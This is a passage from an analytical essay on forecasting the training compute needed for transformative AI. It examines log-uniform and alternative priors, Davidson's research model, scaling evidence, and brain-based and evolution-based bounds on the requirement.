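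The first change requires half of the probability to be below u = 0.5. The second turns 0.5 into 0.13 and reverses the order of the values, so the probability below 0.5 must equal the probability above 0.13. The probability above 0.13 is therefore one half, the same as the probability above 0.5, which leaves none between the two values. The forecaster would have to be certain that the requirement is not between about 10^26.3 and 10^32.5 FLOP. More changes of this kind rule out the rest of the range as well.

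I think we can ignore the second change in practice, because it is a mathematical curiosity and nobody measures compute that way. Norton would answer that a reason to prefer one description is itself knowledge, which a completely ignorant person would not have. He concludes that people can assign equal probabilities only when they already know enough to choose among the descriptions.

Compute is a practical choice because developers decide how much of it to buy, whereas they learn the loss and benchmark scores only afterwards. A forecast that uses projected budgets must eventually give a probability for each amount of compute, whatever variable it starts from. Budgets have also grown multiplicatively, so they are convenient to plot on a logarithmic scale.

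This explains why forecasters ask about log compute, but it does not show that probability should be spread evenly over log compute. Someone who controls an oven's temperature can sensibly ask how likely a cake is to be done at each temperature without assuming that all temperatures are equally likely to work. An even spread needs further support, such as the claim that each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar amount of progress.

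### Whether ignorance is a probability distribution

Norton concludes that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance. He illustrates this with an example from John Maynard Keynes. If a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which, the principle of indifference gives France a probability of 1/3. If we group Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles, it gives France 1/2. Norton proposes that a completely ignorant person should have the same degree of belief in each of the three possibilities and in any combination that leaves out at least one of them.

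These degrees of belief do not add up as probabilities do. Somebody in Norton's state of ignorance would be no more confident that the compute requirement is below 10^40 FLOP than that it is below 10^25. He also acknowledges that this state is hard to update on evidence in the usual way. It may accurately describe having no information at all, but it is hard to see how a forecaster could use it.

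A less drastic alternative is imprecise probability, which represents a person's uncertainty with a set of distributions. For complete ignorance, the set would include every distribution over the range. The chance that the next tenfold increase suffices would then be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and failures up to 10^27 FLOP would not narrow that interval.

A smaller set gives more useful answers. Suppose a forecaster allows every prior in which each order of magnitude is at most 10 percent more or less probable than the one before it. The chance that 10^30 FLOP suffices, before accounting for any failures, then ranges from 19 to 56 percent. I think this range expresses the uncertainty more honestly than the single figure of 35 percent, although the forecaster still has to choose the bounds and the 10 percent limit. Norton objects to using sets of priors at all, because they imitate a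 non-additive state of belief with additive distributions.

People who use these forecasts may reply that they have to act on some number. A funder choosing between a project that is useful only if transformative AI comes soon and one that is useful only if it comes late needs to know roughly how likely each case is. A funder who refuses to give a probability still has to choose, and their choice will often reveal the probability they implicitly used.

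But needing a number does not justify any particular one, and the choice can change which option looks better. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) discusses two options whose payoffs depend on which of two states the world is in. The first option has a payoff of 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while the second option has payoffs of 1 and 7. If the states are equally likely, the first option is worth 5 on average and the second 4. If we split the second state into two duplicates and give all three states equal probability, the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option looks better.

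The same thing can happen with compute requirements. Suppose the two states are a requirement below 10^30 FLOP and one above it. A forecaster who treats them as equally likely prefers the first option. A forecaster with a log-uniform prior from 10^24 to 10^41 gives them probabilities of 6/17 and 11/17, so the first option is worth 4.1 and the second 4.9. Both forecasters could say they know nothing about the requirement and are treating the possibilities equally, but they would fund different projects.

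## The argument that each tenfold increase brings similar progress

A forecaster can also defend a log-uniform prior by claiming that every tenfold increase in training compute advances AI by about the same amount. If so, no particular increase stands out as the most likely to produce a transformative system. This defence depends on facts about AI research rather than on complete ignorance of how much compute is needed. Davidson, who gives an explicit version of it, says his investigation made him less willing to trust priors that appeal to simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy.

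### A model of research

Davidson adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, the speed of technological progress depends on the number of researchers and on the level technology has already reached. Davidson replaces the number of researchers with the rate at which the largest training run grows:

dA/dt = δ (dC/dt) A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, C is the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop one AI system, and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new work. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make later ones easier, while a negative φ means that later discoveries get harder, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

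Davidson assumes that φ is less than 1. If φ is 1 or more, Jones's model predicts that technology's percentage growth rate keeps rising as the number of researchers increases. But in the twentieth century, technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

To find how A depends on C, we divide both sides by A^φ and integrate, starting from negligible amounts of both:

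A^(1 − φ) / (1 − φ) = δC

Solving for A gives

A = kC^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ)

where k is another positive constant. If φ is 0.5, m is 2, and a tenfold increase in compute raises A a hundredfold. If φ is −1, m is 0.5, and the same increase raises A about threefold. In both cases the multiplier is the same at every scale, so going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP multiplies A by as much as going from 10^35 to 10^36.

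Davidson then adds the premise that each 1 percent increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Since a 1 percent increase in C always raises A by the same percentage, each 1 percent increase in C also has a constant, unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster doesn't need to know φ, as long as it is below 1.

If φ were exactly 1, A would grow exponentially with C, so equal additions of compute, rather than equal multiples, would bring equal percentage gains in technology. Davidson sees no empirical support for φ = 1, but his evidence is about researchers, and he applies it to compute by analogy.

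The premise about A is harder to test because the level of AI technology has no natural unit. Davidson uses percentages because each successive 1 percent increase seems to involve a similar amount of qualitative progress. Measuring technology by the logarithm of his A would give different percentages for the same history, and the same premise would then give a different prior over compute. The equation only converts an assumption about technology into one about compute.

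### Why Davidson counts percentages

Davidson doubts the alternative assumption that equal absolute increases in A, or in C, are equally likely to produce AGI. Under that assumption, later 1 percent increases would be more likely to produce AGI than earlier ones, because they are larger in absolute terms. Davidson's reason for doubt is that later 1 percent increases do not seem to bring impressive breakthroughs more often than earlier ones did.

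He also objects that absolute increases concentrate the probability in one or two orders of magnitude. Suppose every additional 10^27 FLOP has the same known chance of being enough, and the median requirement is 10^30 FLOP. The probability that 10^29 FLOP would suffice is then about 7 percent, and for 10^31 FLOP it is 99.9 percent. The two orders of magnitude around the median therefore contain 93 percent of the probability. If the chance is unknown, and the forecaster describes it with Davidson's usual settings, that range still contains 82 percent.

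When inputs grow exponentially, such a distribution also concentrates most of the probability in a period of about 20 years. In a similar model based on researchers' working time, a thousand years of failure, with effort growing exponentially throughout, would leave the forecaster just as confident of success in the following year, because each year adds so much to the total work done. Davidson considers this unreasonable.

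These are good reasons to reject absolute increases, but not all of them are evidence about how research progresses. Davidson chooses percentage increases partly because absolute increases give a more confident answer than he thinks anyone should have. To that extent, his argument still relies on the forecaster's ignorance about scale.

### What a constant chance implies

Suppose the forecaster knows that each tenfold increase has a chance p of being enough, given that all smaller amounts have failed. The probability that n successive increases all fail is (1 − p)^n. If they start from L, the probability that the requirement T exceeds t is

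P(T > t) = (t/L)^(−a), with a = −log(1 − p)

using base-10 logarithms. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution. With p at 1/17, the density is proportional to 1/t^1.026, which is very close to the 1/t of the log-uniform prior. However, the Pareto distribution has no upper bound, and each order of magnitude has slightly less probability than the one before it.

A known constant chance is hard to believe after enough failures. Davidson thinks a 1 in 300 chance of AGI per year is a reasonable starting point, but says it would not be reasonable after 10,000 years of failed effort. He therefore treats the chance as unknown and describes it with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

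1 / (γ + n/α)

where 1/γ is the chance of success on the first trial. The number α, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how strongly the forecaster resists changing their mind. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. As α grows without limit, failures stop having any effect and the chance becomes constant.

The number of trials needed then has a beta-geometric distribution. In the table below, each trial is a tenfold increase in compute, α is 1, and all three distributions start at 10^24 FLOP with a 1 in 17 chance of success on the first increase.

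| | Log-uniform | Pareto | Beta-geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability of a requirement from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Initial probability of a requirement from 10^40 to 10^41 FLOP | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Chance that the next tenfold increase suffices after 10^27 FLOP has failed | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Chance that the next tenfold increase suffices after 10^40 FLOP has failed | 100% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
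| Initial probability that nothing up to 10^41 FLOP suffices | 0% | 36% | 48% |

Davidson's premise is about the chance that a tenfold increase in compute produces transformative AI once developers reach it, whereas the log-uniform prior gives every tenfold increase the same probability at the outset. If the chance of success is constant, later increases are less likely to be the one that succeeds, because developers reach them only if all the earlier ones fail. If the chance is unknown, each failure also lowers the forecaster's estimate of it, which makes success at a later increase even less likely.

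The research model therefore supports measuring compute in ratios, but it does not produce a log-uniform prior. To get one, the forecaster needs a separate reason to expect success by the upper bound. Suppose the chance per tenfold increase is tiny, but the forecaster knows for some other reason that 10^41 FLOP would certainly be enough. Conditional on success within the range, each order of magnitude is then almost equally likely. If the chance is 1 percent per tenfold increase, the last of the 17 orders of magnitude is 85 percent as likely as the first.

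The choice of distribution matters much less for the next few orders of magnitude. If 10^27 FLOP has not been enough, the chance that 10^30 would be enough is 21 percent under the log-uniform prior, 17 percent under the Pareto distribution and 14 percent under the beta-geometric. Davidson expects that replacing his framework while keeping his other judgements fixed would change his forecast by less than a factor of two, and these differences are smaller than that.

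### Progress towards a fixed goal

People who say that each tenfold increase in compute brings similar progress may mean that each one covers the same distance towards transformative AI, rather than that each is a separate chance of success. Transformative AI then arrives once the increases add up to the full distance, which is unknown. If that distance is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 17 tenfold increases, the prior over training compute is log-uniform.

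This argument makes the rising conditional chance easier to justify, because a tenfold increase that fails to produce transformative AI is no reason to expect less progress from the next one. However, it doesn't establish how much progress transformative AI requires. The forecaster still has to assume that 17 tenfold increases are enough and that each is equally likely to be the one that produces transformative AI, which is the principle of indifference again.

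Davidson considers a model between these two views, in which researchers must complete several tasks to build AGI. If each task has its own unknown chance of success, finishing all of them in the first few trials is very unlikely. The probability of completing AGI rises at first and later falls, so this model doesn't produce an even spread either. In his calculations, it gives similar results to the simpler model after 20 to 50 years of research, because by then only a few tasks may remain.

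### Capability gained per tenfold increase

Whether equal multiples of compute bring similar progress is partly an empirical question. The best-known early evidence is the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which relate a model's training compute to its performance under controlled conditions. In these laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of a language model's remaining reducible loss. Progress is therefore similar when measured as a fraction of that loss, though the absolute reduction shrinks each time.

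Benchmark scores are closer to what people mean by capability. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that above 10^24 FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. The gain is about 17 points on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, but that trend is much noisier.

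This is roughly what the argument predicts, but only over a short range. GPQA Diamond questions have four answer choices, so guessing gives 25 percent. At 12 points per tenfold increase, a model would go from guessing to a perfect score in just over six orders of magnitude, while the range from 10^24 to 10^41 spans 17. Newer models also score higher than older ones trained with the same compute, so part of the apparent gain may come from better algorithms. The trends leave out many of the strongest models, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI has no estimates of their compute.

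A straight line can't continue once scores approach their maximum. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits S-shaped curves instead. It estimates a high level of performance that models with a given amount of pre-training compute can reach after post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text. The best attainable scores after post-training rise with compute much more consistently than scores before it, when models with more compute sometimes do worse than models with less.

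On an S-shaped curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds a different number of percentage points. Suppose each increase triples the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of correct to incorrect answers). Accuracy that starts at 10 percent then rises to 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent. The gains are 15, 25, 25 and 15 points, even though the odds triple each time. A defender of similar progress can measure it by the odds, but would need a reason to think the odds track what matters for transformative AI.

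*Prescriptive Scaling* also separates performance into several underlying dimensions and finds that only one rises clearly with pre-training compute. This gives some support to summarising capability with a single number, but if transformative AI depends on a skill outside that dimension, ten times as much compute may bring little progress towards it.

Combining many benchmarks avoids the limits of any single test. Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. It estimates their relative difficulty using results from models that have taken several of them, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. The index can therefore keep rising after models have mastered the easier tests.

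*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, estimates how much capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. The slope is 0.18 for the first family of Meta's LLaMA models, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. On these estimates, a tenfold increase in compute brought only 60 percent as much improvement in LLaMA 3.1 as in LLaMA 2. The paper warns that algorithmic progress may change the slope, so that better algorithms save more compute at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21.

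Progress at the frontier has been uneven too. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year throughout, the best score rose by about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute in the first period and 21 points in the second. Both figures include the effect of better algorithms, and the index is very uncertain before 2023. Even so, a near doubling is hard to reconcile with a constant return to training compute.

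The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

These results support a weaker version of the premise, that within one family of models and over a few orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute tends to bring a fairly similar gain when measured on a suitable scale. They provide no evidence that the gain stays the same up to 10^41 FLOP, about 14 orders of magnitude beyond the largest run so far.

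### From capability to automation

Whether AI is transformative depends on what it does in the economy, so a steady rise in capability could still have very uneven effects. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an older Epoch AI article, discusses emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. For example, a model may be unable to predict a number sequence until it learns the rule, and then predict it perfectly. The article argues that most economically important work is different because it combines many skills, and average performance over many tasks tends to rise smoothly.

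Thomas Kwa offers a more specific model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In the model, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100 percent. Research progress depends on labour and compute, and software efficiency follows a Jones model, the same kind that Davidson adapts.

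The curve's horizontal axis is the logarithm of software efficiency in one copy of the note and the logarithm of effective compute in another METR copy, so the automated fraction depends on a different quantity in each. Neither quantity is the physical compute of the largest training run.

Kwa assumes that automated tasks cannot substitute for the remaining ones. If AI does a fraction f of the work very quickly and people still do the rest, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Suppose again that each tenfold increase in effective compute triples the odds, which here are the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. Starting from 50 percent automation, three successive tenfold increases raise it to 75, 90 and 96 percent, and research goes from 2 times as fast to 4, 10 and 28 times.

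Each tenfold increase adds less automation than the last but comes closer to tripling the speed of research. Progress therefore appears to diminish when measured by the fraction of tasks automated, but research speed shows roughly constant percentage gains, as in Davidson's power law. Kwa says he built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours and may change his mind about some of its assumptions, so it illustrates this ambiguity better than it supports a particular curve.

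### Progress without a larger training run

GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite probably using less training compute. This is a problem for any model in which progress comes from the largest training run. Davidson's C is the most compute used in any training run so far, so a smaller run does not count as a trial.

Davidson acknowledges that the largest run is a proxy. He would ideally count all the compute used in AI research, including experiments, but finds this harder to measure and forecast. Counting it all would account for GPT-5 better, because it would include the preparatory experiments, but the prior would then need different bounds from one over a single training run.

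Better methods also account for much of the progress that the simple model attributes to larger training runs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. It also estimates that, with better algorithms and post-training included, the capabilities of the best models have improved as if physical compute were growing more than thirtyfold a year. At these rates, a tenfold increase in physical compute coincides with a combined gain equivalent to about 180 times as much compute.

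This need not undermine the power law, because algorithms that always improved in step with physical compute would only increase the exponent m. Epoch AI's compute-based framework gives some reasons to expect algorithms to improve as compute grows. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and some methods only become useful on larger systems. Algorithms and hardware have also contributed similar amounts to progress in areas such as chess engines. The article presents this explanation as tentative, and the example of GPT-5 suggests that algorithmic progress and physical compute can diverge, at least for a while.

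Davidson's own figures suggest that research effort matters independently of compute. He infers from the fall in compute needed for image recognition that one doubling of the total time researchers had spent on AI was equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute. A forecaster who uses effective compute can include these gains, but then has to predict algorithmic progress as well as the size of training runs.

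The shift towards reinforcement learning creates a different difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. The compute this uses counts towards the training total, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may not bring the same gain as one used for predicting text. Two runs of 10^27 FLOP could therefore produce quite different systems, depending on how developers divide the compute between the two methods.

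The training compute total excludes inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer questions and carry out tasks after training. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem by using more inference compute, so a smaller training run may be enough if developers can afford to run the model for longer on each problem. The requirement is then a set of combinations of training and inference compute.

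Suppose each tenfold increase in inference compute per task could replace a threefold increase in training compute, lowering the training requirement by about half an order of magnitude. A log-uniform prior would keep its shape, but both bounds would move down by that amount. If extra inference only helped models above a certain size, the shape would change too. A forecaster who gives a single number for the training requirement therefore has to specify how much inference compute and which algorithms it assumes.

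## Choosing the lower bound: the computation of one brain

Both lower bounds used so far come from the human brain. The 10^24 FLOP bound is lifetime compute, the computation a brain has done by adulthood, and the 10^21 FLOP bound is Davidson's brain debugging compute, which covers two weeks of brain computation. Each figure is a rate of computation multiplied by a length of time, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the rate.

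### Estimating the brain's rate

Davidson and Cotra both rely on Carlsmith's (2020) study of this rate, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods.

The method he trusts most counts the signals between brain cells. Neurons communicate mainly at synapses, junctions where an electrical pulse in one cell releases chemicals that affect the next. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 2 pulses a second, for a total of about 10^13 to 10^15 pulses a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one pulse, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

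Another method takes an AI system that does a task also done by one part of the brain, and scales up its computation to the whole brain. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains very roughly 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. If it did nothing but classify images, the whole brain would perform the equivalent of 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. If classification took up only 1 percent of its capacity, the estimate would be a hundred times higher. Nobody knows the true share, which is one reason Carlsmith gives this method less weight.

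Physics also limits how much computation a brain can do. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider such arguments airtight, but he thinks the brain is unlikely to exceed the limits they suggest.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He warns that the experts he interviewed may lean towards low figures, and that neuroscience is far from settling the question. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range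 of situations.

### From a rate to two bounds

Davidson uses 10^15 FLOP/s for both bounds. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds and two weeks is about 10^6, so

lifetime compute = 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

brain debugging compute = 10^15 × 10^6 = 10^21 FLOP

Any error in the rate carries straight through to both results.

| Brain's rate | Brain debugging compute | Lifetime compute |
|---|---|---|
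| 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10^19 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, his central figure | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range | 10^23 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^21 FLOP/s, which he thinks is probably more than enough | 10^27 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |

The number of years counted matters much less. Counting 18 years instead of 30 would reduce lifetime compute by 40 percent, or about a fifth of an order of magnitude.

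### Why either figure might be a floor

The argument from lifetime compute begins with the fact that children become generally intelligent. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, a learner that starts like a newborn needs only about 10^24 FLOP to reach adult intelligence. This shows that the compute requirement could be as low as 10^24 FLOP, but it doesn't rule out a lower one. To use 10^24 FLOP as a floor, a forecaster must also believe that developers won't build a system that learns with less computation than a child.

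Brain debugging compute depends on a weaker claim. Davidson supposes that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to fix bugs and check that it works. If so, developing AGI will take at least 10^21 FLOP.

Two weeks is very lenient by the standards of machine learning. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image and about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A brain-sized system developed with 10^21 FLOP would have used only a million times the computation it needs to run for one second. Epoch AI's definition of training compute excludes tests after training, but a system that learned at all like ResNet-152 would have used more computation during training than it needs to run for two weeks.

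Better algorithms lower the training compute needed for transformative AI but don't change how much computation the brain does. Both brain-based floors will therefore hold in 2040 only if they hold for algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

### Davidson's choice

Davidson starts his log-uniform model at 10^21 FLOP because he designed it for somebody who thinks AGI is unlikely with less compute than that. He uses lifetime compute in a separate model, the lifetime anchor, which gives a 50 percent chance of AGI by the time the largest training run reaches 10^24 FLOP. He treats 10^24 as a midpoint in this model because developers might need either more or less computation than a child does.

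The lifetime anchor uses Davidson's main framework and starts with the compute that a dollar bought in 1956, about 10^6 FLOP by his price figures. He then sets the initial chance of success so that the total probability reaches 50 percent at 10^24 FLOP. With his usual settings, this puts about 45 percent of the probability below 10^21 FLOP and only about 5 percent between 10^21 and 10^24. Under the lifetime anchor, most of the expected success would therefore come from systems that the brain debugging argument rules out.

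In a footnote, Davidson explains why he doesn't combine the two hypotheses, which would mean giving AGI no chance below 10^21 and a 50 percent chance by 10^24. The combination would put half of the probability into a gap of only three orders of magnitude, which he calls unreasonably confident when both hypotheses are so speculative. His log-uniform model gives the same gap 12 percent. The combination would also raise the probability of AGI by 2036 to between 30 and 50 percent.

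He also thinks the two hypotheses contradict each other. Someone who treats lifetime compute as a midpoint probably thinks AGI might run on much less computation than a brain, which the brain debugging hypothesis rules out.

The absence of AGI by 2020 lowers the lifetime anchor's forecast much more than the log-uniform model's. GPT-3's training run used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, almost the midpoint of the lifetime anchor, so the failure to reach AGI by then roughly halves that model's chance of success on the next trial. A forecaster who initially gives a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible would raise that chance to about 40 percent by 2020 under the lifetime anchor, compared with 22 percent under the log-uniform model.

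For a log-uniform prior, 10^21 is a better lower bound than 10^24. The prior gives no probability to values below its lower bound, so a forecaster should be nearly certain of that bound. Starting at 10^24 would mean being certain that no system could learn more efficiently than a child, and few people have grounds for that. The choice hardly affects present forecasts, because training runs have already passed both figures.

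### Machines that need less than a brain

Even 10^21 may be too high, because the brain probably doesn't perform every task in the most efficient way. Evolution had to build it from living cells, within a tight energy budget, and could only modify what already existed. Carlsmith's methods indicate how much computation would be enough. He says that none of them directly estimates the minimum, since the best way of doing a task may not resemble the brain's way.

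One reply is that early versions of a technology are rarely efficient. Cotra centres her estimate for a transformative model on 10^16 FLOP per second of human-speed work, ten times her figure for the brain. She adjusted upward based on her view of how sophisticated AI designs were in 2020. At her rate, brain debugging compute would be 10^22 FLOP and lifetime compute 10^25 FLOP. Others could reasonably adjust downward, especially after several more years of algorithmic progress.

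A second reply is that developers have already tried the lower amounts. GPT-2 used more than 10^21 FLOP in 2019 without coming close to AGI, so a forecaster can discount 10^20 without relying on a theory of the brain. But that run only tested the algorithms of 2019. The brain's computation is still relevant to whether a much better algorithm could succeed with as little compute as GPT-2 used.

### What a newborn brain already contains

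Lifetime compute may also be too low, because it counts only the learning that happens after birth. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution gave the newborn brain an elaborate structure, along with drives and learning rules that suit the world the child will live in. If AI developers have to discover an equivalent starting point by computation, they will need more than 10^24 FLOP, and perhaps enormously more.

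Cotra suggests that a transformative system may need abilities that natural selection shaped with feedback only once per generation, which is a very slow way to learn. Much of her uncertainty is about how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change has improved its performance. When she scales up the neural networks of 2020 to her transformative model, the median training requirement ranges from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending mostly on this quantity. At 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, even the lower figure amounts to about 10^15 seconds, or roughly a million childhoods.

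The small size of the human genome is a reason to think evolution's contribution is limited. The genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, so it can't specify the strength of each of 10^14 or more synapses. Most of the detail in an adult brain must therefore come from growth and learning. But the inherited part could still take a lot of computation to find, just as guessing a password of ten random lower-case letters might take more than 10^14 attempts, even though the password takes up only a few bytes.

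AI developers also have advantages that evolution lacked. They can design a learning system deliberately, copy ideas that worked elsewhere, and train the system on text that records much of what people know. Training compute doesn't include the work that went into the design, the ideas or the text. Developers may therefore get much of what a newborn inherits without repeating the evolutionary search that produced it.

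It is unclear how large these advantages are, but the objection is stronger against lifetime compute as an estimate than as a lower bound. A forecaster who expects developers to use compute to replicate some of evolution's work can keep a low bound and give more probability to higher requirements. A log-uniform prior that extends up to evolution compute already puts most of its probability far above 10^24 FLOP.

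### A much higher figure for the brain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain's rate at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, five or six orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central figure. They use it to estimate whether AGI could do a person's work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. At their rate, brain debugging compute would be 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and lifetime compute would be 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP. The largest training runs so far would only just have reached the lower of these two floors.

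The estimates disagree partly because they differ on how closely a computer has to copy the brain. AI Impacts (2015), a survey of earlier figures, reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain at three levels of detail as 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and his results suggested less than 10^15 FLOP/s. A full emulation has to reproduce processes inside cells that may make no difference to how well a person writes a letter or proves a theorem.

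Carlsmith considers several processes that a count of pulses leaves out, and doubts that they would raise the total much. Neurons also release larger molecules called neuropeptides, but these spread slowly, often act on whole groups of cells, and may take several hundred pulses to release. The brain has about as many glia (its other main type of cell) as neurons. If each glial cell needed as much computation as a neuron, including glia would about double the total, an increase of less than a third of an order of magnitude. Glia probably do less computation than neurons, since one estimate puts a non-neuronal cell's energy use at 3 percent of a neuron's.

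The energy limit also makes the higher figure less plausible. At 10^21 operations a second, a 20-watt brain could erase only about seven bits per operation, even if it worked as efficiently as physics allows. The higher figure could still be right, because a computer might need many FLOP to imitate one simple event in a cell. But a defender of that figure then has to explain why good performance requires imitating those events.

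Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are very unsure how much computation AGI would need. They think it might need far less than a brain because engineers face fewer design constraints, and they give an 80 percent chance that its requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. The bottom of that interval is 10^16 FLOP/s, the same as Cotra's central figure for a transformative model. Carlsmith also gives some probability to a rate of 10^20 FLOP/s. The lower bound should reflect the lowest rate that is still plausible, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is only a weak reason to raise it, though it is a good reason to consider higher requirements.

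### After training runs passed 10^24 FLOP

Training runs passed lifetime compute (10^24 FLOP) years ago. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 20 times as much, and GPT-6 Astra used almost a thousand times as much. If Astra qualifies as AGI, lifetime compute will have been too low by at most three orders of magnitude, which is a good estimate by the standards of this field. If Astra doesn't qualify, lifetime compute was not enough with the algorithms developers had when they reached it.

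The most obvious explanation is that these systems learn less efficiently than children. Cotra puts the speed of conversation at about 2.5 words a second. At that rate, someone listening nonstop for 30 years would hear about 2.4 billion words, while language models train on trillions. Children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that developers have not built the efficient learner that the lifetime argument describes.

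The brain's rate might also be higher than 10^15 FLOP/s. At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, lifetime compute is 10^26 FLOP, which only the largest recent training runs have passed. No run has come near the lifetime compute implied by the rate Allyn-Feuer and Sanders propose. We can't tell from the absence of AGI at 10^24 FLOP whether the brain's rate is higher, models learn less efficiently than brains, or models lack structure that brains inherit.

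Under a log-uniform prior, training compute is likely to pass the lower bound without success. With bounds at 10^24 and 10^41, the prior gives an 82 percent chance that 10^27 FLOP will not be enough. The lifetime anchor fares a little worse, giving a 46 percent chance of no AGI by 10^27 FLOP, compared with 76 percent for Davidson's log-uniform model. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in these two models would now lower the lifetime anchor's weight from 50 to 38 percent. The change is modest because the lifetime anchor gave only about even odds of success by 10^27 FLOP.

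The failed runs also don't show that 10^24 FLOP can never be enough. Each run tested one combination of algorithm and data. Training runs of that size were once near the limit of what anyone could do, but they are now small enough for developers to try many more combinations. If one of those combinations learned as efficiently as a child, the physical compute requirement could fall below the amounts used in runs that failed. A forecaster who rules out everything up to the largest run must therefore either count compute in effective FLOP or keep some probability that the requirement will fall back to lower amounts.

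## Choosing the upper bound: the computation of evolution

The upper bound of 10^41 FLOP is Cotra's estimate of evolution compute, the total computation done by all nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans. Unlike a newborn child, evolution started with almost nothing, so this much computation might be enough to produce general intelligence from scratch.

### Multiplying three factors

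Cotra's estimate is a product:

evolution compute = time × animals alive at once × computation per animal

Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. Six hundred million years is about 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

For the other two factors, she compares the smallest animals with the largest brains. About 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any time. The well-studied nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumes that each worm does about 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 worms, the total is 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each do about 7 × 10^24, slightly less than the worms. The human population was far smaller for most of our history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Cotra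 therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

A tenfold error in any factor moves the total by one order of magnitude. The table changes one factor at a time. Its last row applies Carlsmith's ranges for human synapses to a worm with 7,500 synapses.

| Factor | Central value | Alternative | Evolution compute with the alternative |
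|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10^16 seconds | 3 × 10^16 seconds (a billion years) | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
| Animals alive at once | 10^21 | 10^20 to 10^22 | 10^40 to 10^42 FLOP |
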